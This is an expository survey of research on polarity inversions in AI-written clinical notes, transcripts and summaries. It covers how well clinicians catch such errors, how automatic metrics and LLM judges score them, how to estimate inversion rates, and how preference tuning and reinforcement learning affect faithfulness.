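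There seems to be no published study from 2026 that planted errors in scribe notes and counted how many of them clinicians caught. The closest is a small experiment in *CARE* (2026), which presents a system that flags possible errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared AI summaries of doctor's visits and hospital stays with the source text. They highlighted important content that was missing and edited the summaries. The errors occurred naturally, and GPT-5 had labelled them in advance. In the 38 reviews without help from the system, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences.

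These rates are better than in the message study, but the reviewers still missed many errors, even with the source open and 11.4 minutes spent per review. A doctor who spent that long on each of 20 notes a day would need almost four hours. The three clinicians also differed widely, finding 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions.

Both percentages are rough. The clinicians highlighted about 33 passages per review, and GPT-5 had labelled only 15% of them as important omissions, so many of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what is important. The 47% may overstate detection, because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which can remove a false sentence without anyone noticing it was false.

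### Recall, recognition and the place of inversions

Biro suggests in the scribe study that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. To notice that a note leaves out an allergy, a doctor has to recall the allergy unprompted, perhaps after seeing several other patients. A wrong statement is on the page, so the doctor only has to recognize it as wrong.

An inversion also appears on the page, but it is probably harder to recognize than most wrong statements. If a note lists a drug that nobody mentioned, the doctor may notice that the name is unfamiliar. If it says that the patient has chest pain when the patient denied it, the doctor will remember discussing chest pain, and that familiarity makes the sentence seem right. To notice the error, the doctor has to recall the patient's answer. Catching an inversion from memory therefore takes almost as much recall as catching an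 omission.

How hard this is depends on the answer. A doctor who spent five minutes trying to persuade a patient to take a statin will probably remember the refusal, but is much less likely to remember a "no" to the 14th of 30 routine questions.

This is an inference, and the available figures don't show the expected gap even between omissions and ordinary wrong statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the message study caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind. In the CARE experiment, clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions and 47% of unsupported sentences. But the CARE clinicians could look everything up in the source, and the physicians in the message study had the patient's message in front of them. Neither experiment tested the situation where memory matters most, when a doctor signs notes in the evening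 without replaying any recordings.

### Clean text and confident text

When checkers can't look everything up, they may fall back on how the text reads. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) shows which features headache specialists notice. Ten specialists each wrote a short answer to a clinical question, based on published research. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using a search tool. The specialists then judged the four answers to each of five questions they hadn't written about, without knowing who had written which.

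They picked out the human answer in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with 25% expected by chance. Readers in the experiment described earlier did no better than chance with research abstracts, but these specialists knew the field and could compare four answers side by side. Some took grammatical slips or a missing word as signs of a human author. Reviewers also listed "lack of mistakes" and "absence of errors and omissions" as features of the answers they suspected were AI-written.

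The specialists' own scores don't support that impression. They deducted one point from ten for each flaw in correctness, and GPT-4o's answers averaged 8.16, or nearly two flaws each. The human answers averaged 9.14 and Sonnet's 9.12. The AI answers probably lacked only the visible kind of mistake, so a checker who takes tidy text as a sign of care may miss a reversal. But Lozano and colleagues don't report how many reviewers made the comment about missing mistakes, and the answers date from early 2025.

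Tone can mislead raters as well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers of varying assertiveness and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors raters perceived. The models are long out of date, but the finding is about the raters. Medical notes and meeting minutes are assertive by convention, so "Patient reports chest pain" sounds equally certain whether the patient said it clearly or the software guessed from a mumble.

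### Trust, time pressure and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they also gave up some correct answers when the model was wrong, and did so much more often when its answer cited a source that seemed to support it. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice without such a citation and 35% with one.

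The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded by the advice may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still worrying for reversed summaries, because a summary can link to the right article while reversing its finding. A reader who checks only that the link leads to the right topic will miss the error.

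The evidence on whether work pressure makes this worse is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they were under mental load. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that in about 7% of cases AI advice led to errors that were unlikely without it. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it did seem to pull the pathologists' judgments closer to the AI's wrong answers. There were few such cases, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.

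Errors are also uncommon, which may be a more persistent difficulty. Bala (2026), commenting on the Davis pilot, argues that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is almost always right. At the pilot's rate, a physician would find a serious error about once in 19 notes. In the strict audit of three commercial scribes, at most one note in 24 had a confirmed polarity flip. A doctor could read carefully for several days, find no flips, and reasonably conclude that checking wasn't worth the effort. Flawed drafts came up more often in the message study, once every four or five messages, so its detection rate may overstate how well people catch errors in everyday use.

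Expert readers sometimes catch AI errors even when those errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and the researchers counted 12 harmful cases in which a pathologist adopted the wrong answer. That is a tenth of the AI's errors, though the pathologists might have got some of the other 108 cases wrong even without AI. They could also examine the slide and form their own view, whereas a doctor reviewing a note has no source to check it against unless she opens the transcript or the recording.

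Evidence on vigilance over longer periods comes mostly from surveys and interviews. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Thirty-eight percent said errors were more common with several patients or carers in the room, which is also when the software is most likely to confuse speakers. Doctors can only report the errors they notice, so the survey can't show whether those who correct few notes have better notes or read them less closely.

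In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, several physicians said they probably trusted the AI scribe more than they should. One assumed it was accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak, where they couldn't catch a reversed answer from memory or by reading the note carefully. Experience can also help, since another physician said that using the tool had taught them its limits and how to work around them. No study seems to have followed the same doctors for months to measure whether they catch fewer errors as they get used to a scribe.

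### Where review works

Checkers do much better when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and others, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, less senior doctors 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%.

The fastest human reader took about 25 seconds per report, so a high detection rate doesn't always require much time. But many of these errors are visible in the text itself. A spelling mistake is obvious, and a report that describes a fracture on the left and then recommends a cast on the right contradicts itself. A lost "no" is just as easy to find if another sentence in the report conflicts with the false finding, but not if every sentence fits it.

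Review also improves dictated notes. O´Kane and colleagues cite a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made with speech recognition. Doctors may not be mainly responsible for that improvement, since transcriptionists made nearly all the corrections in the 2018 study of dictated notes. Hospitals that replace transcriptionists with a language model lose that separate check. O´Kane and colleagues also report that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, or an hour and a half for 20 notes.

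Reviewers who compare a summary with its source can catch polarity inversions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers checked summaries by a GPT model against the original emergency notes. One summary said a HINTS exam, a test of eye movements that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem, was positive when it was negative. Another described a pelvic scan as normal when it wasn't. A third called the patient a former smoker, although the note said the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. All three statements would look ordinary in an emergency summary, and the reviewers could tell they were false because they had the original notes.

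## Whether automatic measures detect a reversed meaning

Researchers and developers often score summaries and transcripts automatically. A good measure should give a much worse score to a text that reverses the meaning of its source than to one that rewords it faithfully, but some of the most widely used measures give the reversed text a better score.

### One deleted "not"

A traveler says, "I chose the 8:15 flight because I am not worried about the price," and asks for a refundable ticket on that flight. The transcript leaves out the "not". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this example in *SITAR* to compare measures of transcription quality. One of the 19 words in the statement and request is missing, so the word error rate (WER) is 1/19, or 0.0526.

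Measures of word overlap do no better. ROUGE, long the standard measure for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. The simplest version is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in one text + words in the other).

The faulty transcript has 18 words, all of them in the original, so it scores 36/37, or 0.97 out of 1. A faithful paraphrase scores much lower. "Price is no concern, so I picked the 8:15 flight. Please book the refundable ticket" has 15 words and shares 10 with the original, which gives 20/34, or 0.59. Counting pairs of neighboring words instead of single words widens the gap to 0.91 against 0.31.

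BERTScore was meant to solve the problem with paraphrases. It matches each word's vector with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so "picked" can match "chose". In the faulty transcript, every word has an almost identical match in the original, and only the original's "not" lacks one, so the score is 0.9866 out of 1. The experiments on BERT showed that a nearby "not" does change a word's vector, but the change is too small to affect the average much.

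Lu and colleagues also deleted a "not" from three other texts, and in a separate test they added harmless changes to a sentence about a show. The last column gives their own measure, SITAR, on which higher scores are worse:

| Change | WER | BERTScore | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost "not": reason for choosing a flight | 0.0526 | 0.9866 | 0.68 |
| Lost "not": which flight to take | 0.0526 | 0.9668 | 0.71 |
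| Lost "not": whether Maya is free for lunch | 0.0526 | 0.9514 | 0.80 |
| Lost "not": whether Maya will attend a meeting | 0.0526 | 0.9534 | 0.83 |
| "Starts" becomes "start" | 0.0345 | 0.9783 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus fillers, repetitions and lost punctuation | 0.3793 | 0.8611 | 0.32 |

WER and BERTScore both score the sentence full of fillers as worse than any of the four reversals. BERTScore also penalizes "start" for "starts" more than the reversed reason. Because the sentences differ, small gaps between rows mean little, but the overall order is clearly wrong.

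Entailment models and LLM judges should do better, because they assess the relation between two texts instead of their similarity. Given the traveler's original words and the transcript, an entailment model should report a contradiction, and an LLM judge should answer no when asked whether the transcript preserves the meaning. Lu and colleagues didn't run either on this pair, so the evidence has to come from broader tests.

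### Twenty-eight measures and two eye doctors

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) compared 28 measures with clinicians' judgments of real transcription errors. They used 298 patient utterances. Of these, 175 came from the public PriMock57 consultations, transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3, and the other 123 came from telephone calls after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google's Chirp. An automated agent made by Ufonia, where most of the researchers work, conducted the calls.

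Two ophthalmologists saw each correct utterance beside the faulty transcript, along with the preceding turns. They judged whether someone who read only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then met and resolved their disagreements.

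The researchers set aside 20 utterances whose transcripts differed only in fillers such as "um", and scored the other 278 with every measure. This table shows how well some of the scores tracked the clinicians' labels, using the absolute value of Kendall's rank correlation. A value of 0 means a measure's ranking is unrelated to clinical impact. Because there are only three labels, even a perfect measure would score somewhat below 1 under the usual formula.

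| Measure | Correlation with clinical impact |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (overlap of word sequences) | 0.13 |
| WER | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
| SBERT (similarity of whole sentences) | 0.32 |
| Entailment models, three sizes | 0.39–0.42 |

Entailment models did best, but they can still fail badly on a single case. A patient with shallow breathing was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, and answered "Not throat", then confirmed a feeling in the lips. The transcript had "not so" instead of "Not throat". A closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction, and the clinicians rated the error as significant. Another transcript had a harmless error, changing "been feeling fine" to "it's sitting fine". All 28 measures scored the dangerous transcript higher than the harmless one. The largest entailment model scored the dangerous one 0.97 out of 1 and the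 harmless one 0.04.

The throat error is a lost denial, but not a clear reversal, because "not so" is vague. Ellis and colleagues don't report results for negations alone, so the correlations describe clinical errors in general. They also selected badly garbled utterances, with an average WER of about 50%. An error in a sentence that is perfect except for one missing "not" is probably even harder for overlap measures to detect, since nearly all the words match.

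### A tuned judge and its 50 test cases

Ellis and colleagues then built an LLM judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro and refined its prompt with GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on small batches of examples, has a language model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps the most promising versions. The scoring penalized the judge most heavily for calling a significant error harmless. The final prompt lists negation errors, such as "no chest pain" becoming "chest pain", among the significant ones.

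They used 218 of the 298 cases to improve the prompt, 30 to choose between versions, and 50 for the final test. The judge's labels matched the settled ones in 90% of the test cases (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), with a kappa of 0.816. The published scores for each label are consistent with only one set of counts, in which 13 of the 50 errors were significant:

| | Accuracy | Significant errors found |
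|---|---|---|
| Tuned judge | 90% | 11 of 13 |
| Clinician A | 94% | 11 of 13 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 8 of 13 |

The comparison favors the clinicians because they had agreed on the final labels themselves. The judge's 11 out of 13 is impressive, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. There is also no count of the negations among the 13.

The prompt doesn't transfer well to other models. Over five runs, its average kappa was 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.46 with GPT-5 and 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B. This isn't a fair ranking of the models, since Gemini had rewritten the prompt in response to its own mistakes. But a developer who replaces the model behind a judge does have to test the judge again. All of these models are now well behind the strongest ones.

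### Scores that depend on consequences

SITAR, SMART and tcpSemER, all from 2026, try to make a transcript's score depend on what its errors change.

SITAR first divides the differences between a transcript and its reference into separate "gaps". Each gap belongs to one of three levels: it changes only the wording (0), it changes what a listener understands but not the outcome (1), or it changes the outcome (2). The score is

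S = β + Q/3.

Here β is the level of the worst gap, adjusted by a third of a point in borderline cases. Q rises from 0 towards 1 as further gaps accumulate. If all n gaps are at the same level, Q = 1 − ρⁿ⁻¹, with ρ ≈ 0.68. Seven harmless gaps therefore score 0 + 0.9/3 = 0.3, while a single gap that changes the outcome scores 2. Any number of fillers scores lower than one serious reversal. Dividing by the maximum of 7/3 rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, so these two examples become 0.13 and 0.86.

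Assigning the levels takes judgment, and Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol do it for thousands of transcripts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the score from the two texts, so SITAR doesn't need to call a large model. In one test message, the speaker says no one may send a draft to a client until the speaker approves it. Repeating the word "I" scored 0.03, changing "the figures" to "most of the figures" scored 0.32, and turning the prohibition into permission scored 0.76.

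To validate the scores, two doctoral students labelled 120 planted changes and agreed on 90% of them. The researchers used the labels to rank 11 versions of each of 30 texts by severity. SITAR put two versions in the expected order 84% of the time, and 91% of the time when the versions differed in the number of outcome-changing errors. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the 30 texts from 35 candidates by keeping those where SITAR's own scores separated the levels best.

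SITAR clearly separates the four deleted "not"s from harmless noise, but it can't yet reliably rank such reversals by harm across different texts. Lu and colleagues describe Maya's availability for lunch as secondary and the choice of flight as the core of the message, yet the lunch error scores 0.80 and the flight error 0.71.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, keep the large model and give it more context. Their program divides a transcript and its reference into short matching segments. For each segment that differs, an LLM reads the ten utterances before and after it and fills in a form about how the meaning changed and whether a reader could still recover it. Fixed rules then convert the answers into a label, "consequential" or "inconsequential". The Semantic Impact Error Rate (SIER) counts only the consequential errors:

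SIER = word errors in consequential segments / words in the reference.

One reference transcript reads, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One recognizer dropped the "not", making one error in 12 words, while another kept it but added "Uh, well". Word error rate (WER) is 8.33% for the first and 16.67% for the second, so the transcript with the reversed meaning scores better. SIER is 8.33% for the first and 0 for the second.

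Five annotators tested the labels by judging 300 differing segments from each of two collections, Mandarin lessons and English TED talks. In the table, recall is the share of consequential errors a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 21.4% | 91.0% |
| LLM asked directly | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| SMART without context | 82.2% | 82.2% |
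| SMART | 85.7% | 83.0% |

About 30% of the sampled segments were consequential, so flagging segments at random would give a precision of about 30%. BERTScore did no better, even with its cutoff chosen to give the best result on the test data. BERTScore normally compares whole sentences, though, and segments are often only a word or two long, so comparing the two ways of using an LLM is more useful. Breaking the question into parts helped more than adding context, but SMART still missed about one consequential error in six.

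SIER removes harmless errors from the count but doesn't give extra weight to serious ones. If the only error in the transcript of a visit is a lost "don't", SIER and WER are equally low. Reporting the number of consequential errors alongside the rate would be more informative.

The third measure is for conversations with several speakers. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, match each utterance R with the corresponding part of the transcript, H, and compare their sentence vectors. With |R| as the number of words in R, the error for a matched pair is

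error = (1 − similarity of R and H) × |R|.

If the recognizer missed or invented a whole utterance, every word of it counts as an error. tcpSemER is the total error divided by the number of words in the reference. When "it is lovely" became "it is not", WER was 0.33 and the semantic error 0.67. Three extra "yeah"s after a six-word sentence gave a WER of 0.50 but a semantic error of only 0.05.

The first example loses "lovely" as well as gaining a "not", so it isn't a minimal pair. When a sentence only loses a "not", the formula may penalize it less than WER does. The formula counts a 12-word sentence with a similarity of 0.95 as 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 of an error, while WER counts a whole one. The semantic error is larger only if the similarity falls below 11/12, or about 0.92, and losing a "not" may not change the sentence vectors that much. In the test by Ellis and colleagues, a related, smaller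 model rated the "not throat" transcript as closer to its original than the harmless one.

Tawara and colleagues tested whether tcpSemER stays stable under different rules for fillers and spelling. Its scores changed by 3–21%, compared with 17–56% for the version based on word error rate (WER). They didn't compare tcpSemER with human ratings. Like cpWER, it ignores a swap of speaker labels that lasts the whole conversation.

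All three measures need a correct transcript for comparison. They can show how often speech recognition reverses a meaning, but they weren't designed for summaries, which leave out most of the source on purpose.

### From planted negations to LLM judges

In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues made the first large attempt to train a checker for summaries. They created about a million training examples from sentences in news articles and made half of them false by adding or removing "not" or by swapping a name, number or pronoun. They trained a BERT model called FactCC to detect the false examples, then tested it on 503 sentences that summarization models had written.

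FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74.2%. The same BERT model trained on general entailment data reached only 51.5%, barely better than guessing, apparently because training on short sentence pairs didn't prepare it to compare a sentence with a whole article. But the 74.2% covers all types of error together, and the researchers don't report results for each type. They had noticed that real summaries more often had wrong names, numbers and pronouns than negation errors, so FactCC could have missed most of the reversals and still scored well.

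*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model's own probabilities can be used to tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one. Each of 23 models was given an article with one summary of each kind, and the summaries were scored by the probability the model assigned them, corrected for length and for how probable each summary was without the article. With BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, the faithful summary scored higher 72.4% of the time on short BBC summaries. The figure fell to 9.6% when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from the article, which can mislead if, for example, a "he" now seems to refer to someone else. A sentence copied without its "not" is nearly verbatim, so it may also score higher than a faithful summary. The models are old, but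 the high scores for copied text are a reason to be careful with any measure that uses probabilities this way.

An LLM judge instead answers a question about the two texts, but its answer may depend on which text comes first or change from one attempt to the next. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both problems. In each round, their judge answers whether a transcript means the same as its reference, then answers again with the order reversed. A round counts as "same" only if both answers are "same", and the transcript passes if two out of three rounds count as "same".

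Suppose a judge misses 10% of reversals per answer and wrongly objects to 10% of faithful transcripts. If its mistakes were independent, a reversal would survive one round 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and two rounds out of three only about 0.03% of the time. The procedure would still reject 9.5% of faithful transcripts. In practice the benefit of repeated checks must be smaller, because a model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again. Gu and colleagues tested a judge called Interactive ASR, apparently this one or an earlier version, and found high recall (95.5%) but low precision (29.7%), as the calculation predicts.

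The choice of model matters less when the procedure is detailed. With SMART's form, GPT-5.5 found 73.3% of the consequential errors and GPT-5.6 Luna found 88.9%, though Luna also raised more false alarms. Results on longer texts are mixed. MARC, which grades answers about meetings, caught nearly all planted reversals, but the judges in DIAL-SUMMER performed close to chance on natural changes of meaning.

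In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review the papers, without saying what to look for. The benchmark, run in March and June 2026, tested general frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial review tools. An LLM checked which of their comments matched a planted error. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the weakest tool found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

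All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as Litvak's deletion of one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The systems did find other omissions. But a missing statement leaves nothing on the page to question, and the systems were not given the original, unlike someone checking a summary against its source.

A lost "not" is also a deletion, but it leaves a false statement that a judge with the source can check. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about denials that a summary leaves out than about those it reverses. Planted errors can be too easy to find, as in Litvak's first set, where the models found almost all of them. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but adding different models did, so a second check should use a different model.

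Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked.

### How to measure an inversion rate

No existing measure gives a reliable inversion rate by itself, but a developer can estimate the rate by combining an LLM judge with human review. The developer first needs to count inversions separately from other errors, as the Negation Error Rate does for transcripts. A reviewer compares each sentence of the summary with the source and records any inversion and its type. Dropped denials need their own count because the summary has no sentence for them.

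Each inversion also needs a harm rating. The three labels that Ellis and colleagues used are a good starting point. If a summary system makes m inversions of minimal impact and s of significant impact in N sentences, a weighted rate is

(m + w × s) / N,

where w is how many minor inversions one significant inversion is worth. Suppose that in the same number of sentences, system A makes six minor inversions, and system B makes one minor and one significant. With w = 3, A scores 6 and B scores 4, so B looks better. With w = 10, B scores 11 and looks worse. Since the choice of w can decide the ranking, developers should publish the separate counts as well.

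Planted minimal pairs show how many inversions the checker misses. The developer takes sentences that reviewers have confirmed as faithful and reverses only their polarity, by removing a "not", swapping two speakers, or changing "declined" to "accepted". These go back into full summaries, mixed with harmless rewordings that test for false alarms. If the checker finds 54 of 60 planted inversions, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. The number of real inversions is then approximately

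confirmed inversions / recall.

If a checker flags 20 of 3,000 sentences, reviewers confirm 12 of them, and the checker's recall on planted errors is 80%, the estimate is 12/0.8 = 15 inversions, or 0.5% of sentences. The true rate may be higher, because planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Planting some errors where the source contains an unexpected claim helps, since models seem most likely to make and to miss reversals there.

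A person needs to confirm what an automatic checker flags, because inversions are rare. Asgari and colleagues found negation errors in 0.43% of sentences in clinical notes, or 43 in every 10,000. A checker that finds 95% of these errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences would flag about 41 sentences correctly and 199 incorrectly, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Reviewers should rate each sentence separately, because annotators sometimes accept a whole summary when most of it is right.

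The last requirement is a large enough sample. If each sentence independently has a probability p of containing an inversion, the chance of seeing none in n sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 56/12,999, the exact rate in those clinical notes, this gives 694 sentences, or about 24 notes of 29 sentences each. A team that finds no inversions in ten notes has therefore learned very little. Even 24 notes without inversions are compatible with a rate of about 0.43%.

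These numbers are correct only if the checker finds every inversion and the inversions are spread evenly across notes. A checker that finds only half of them would need to read 1,390 sentences, or about 48 notes. If every affected note contained two inversions, the 56 errors would be in only 28 of the 450 notes, and a sample would need 47 notes to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 28.

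Showing that a new version of a system is better takes far more data. A developer would need to check about 11,000 sentences, or about 380 notes, from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.43% to half that rate at the usual 5% significance level.

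## Training models to keep meaning when they shorten

Researchers try to train summarizers not to reverse meaning mainly by showing them pairs of summaries that differ in faithfulness, or by rewarding summaries that pass an automated check. Both methods reduce unsupported statements, but it is much less clear whether they reduce polarity inversions, because no published study seems to count those separately.

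### Why ordinary training barely penalizes a reversal

In supervised fine-tuning, a model reads a source and predicts, token by token, a summary that a person wrote. Training lowers the total loss, which is the sum of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote.

Suppose a summary has 100 tokens, and one of them is the "denies" in "Patient denies chest pain". Model A gives "denies" a probability of 0.9. Model B gives "denies" and "reports" 0.5 each. Both models give each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.8.

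- Loss for A: −99 ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 ≈ 22.20
- Loss for B: −99 ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 ≈ 22.78

B's loss is only 2.6% higher, although B would reverse the symptom about half the time. Raising the probability of the other words from 0.800 to 0.805 would make up the difference. B's loss would also be the same if it had split its probability between "denies" and an equally correct wording. Ordinary training does favor the right word, which helps explain why models get most negations right, but it penalizes a reversal no more than an unexpected synonym.

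Human-written summaries used for training can also teach models to make errors. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) cite a finding that articles entail only 20% of the reference summaries in XSum, a standard collection of BBC news. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model trained on these examples learns to add facts that aren't in the source.

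### Preference tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of summaries of the same source, one preferred and one rejected. For source x, preferred summary w and rejected summary l, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how close the model stays to π₀. The loss falls as the preferred summary becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable.

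Suppose the two summaries differ only in "denies" and "reports", and the model initially gives each word a probability of 0.5. The words before that point have the same probability in both summaries, so they cancel. If the later words cancel too, the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. Raising "denies" to 0.9 and lowering "reports" to 0.1 makes the bracketed term ln 9. With β = 0.5, the loss then falls by 58% to −ln 0.75, or 0.29. The same improvement lowered the ordinary loss by under 3%.

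Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, built nearly identical pairs without human labels. A model wrote two similar summaries of each source, and two automatic measures scored them for faithfulness. The researchers kept a pair only if both measures favored the same summary, which removed 27–37% of pairs. They then compared the result with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's overall preferences. These are scores for summaries of Reddit posts on AlignScore, an entailment-based measure that runs from 0 to 100:

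| Model | Before | After RLHF | After training on faithfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

On XSum, the score of BART, the oldest and smallest of the models, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while that of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 82.5 to 83.2. Training also made the summaries less detailed, because the models left out particulars that they might have got wrong. Overlap with the human summaries fell slightly in most cases.

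The experiment also shows that correct labels matter. With BART on XSum, training on nearly identical pairs scored 86.6, against 72.0 for very different ones. But when Ye and colleagues labelled similar pairs by always preferring the output of the method that is more faithful on average, the score barely changed with one kind of pair and fell to 36.3 with another. A minimal pair focuses training on one difference, so mislabelling a reversed sentence as the better one would teach the model the reversal just as efficiently.

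Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made their rejected summaries from good ones by replacing names and other specifics with false values, then paraphrasing some sentences and adding unsupported details. For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of faithful statements was 72% before training, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after DPO. Both methods reached 93% at 3 billion parameters and 96% at 7 billion. The smallest model reached only 71% when the rejected summaries contained only swapped specifics, and heavy corruption also worked less well than light corruption. The largest commercial models may therefore gain little from this method, though nobody has reported trying it on them.

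### The nearest thing to a separate count

One experiment separates statements that contradict the source from those that merely lack support. Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. A detector flagged doubtful passages in a first draft, and the model revised them. The draft then became the rejected summary and the revision the preferred one, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary marked the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found:

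| Training | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference tuning | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference tuning cut unsupported statements by two-thirds but left the number of contradictions unchanged, so their share of all errors rose from 28% to 53%. The paper's headline figure, a 48% reduction in hallucinations, is accurate but would mislead a reader who wanted fewer reversals.

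With counts this small, 8 against 8 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about two-thirds to a tripling, assuming the errors were independent. "Contradicted" also includes errors other than inversions, such as a pacemaker rate of 50 where the notes give 40.

The pattern has a plausible explanation, though. The best-performing model learned from pairs built with MedCat, a program that links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard vocabularies and looks for mismatches. If the source reads "denies chest pain" and the summary reads "has chest pain", the term "chest pain" appears in both, so this kind of check could miss the error. One result counts against this explanation. When Llama revised its drafts with MedCat's help, only one contradiction remained, so the preferred summaries in training probably had few of them too. The model may have failed to learn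 from those summaries, or the pattern may be due entirely to chance.

Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, yet the average fluency rating from clinicians rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5. Clinicians draw on more than the hospital notes when they write discharge instructions, so the model probably learned to add facts, as models trained on XSum do. GPT-5, which the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, had the highest fluency rating (4.73) but made 36 errors, more than Llama without fine-tuning.

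### Rewards for whole summaries

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a summary, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained a model this way to summarize chat conversations. Their method samples several summaries of one conversation and favors those that score above the group's average. The first version of the reward combined BERTScore, length and word overlap with a human summary. The second added a rubric, scored by a language model, that weighted key information at 40%, implied meaning at 30%, faithfulness at 20% and conciseness at 10%.

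When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, adding the rubric raised the share of supported claims from 69% to 84%, according to a separate detector, and lowered ROUGE-1 from 50.8 to 49.8. The paper lists misattributed responsibility as a typical error in such summaries but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

With these weights, an overall score can hide a reversal. A summary that turns a refusal into consent but is otherwise perfect could lose all 20 points for faithfulness and still score 80, the same as an accurate summary that omits half the key information. A careful grader would deduct more, because the rubric requires summaries to include any refusal.

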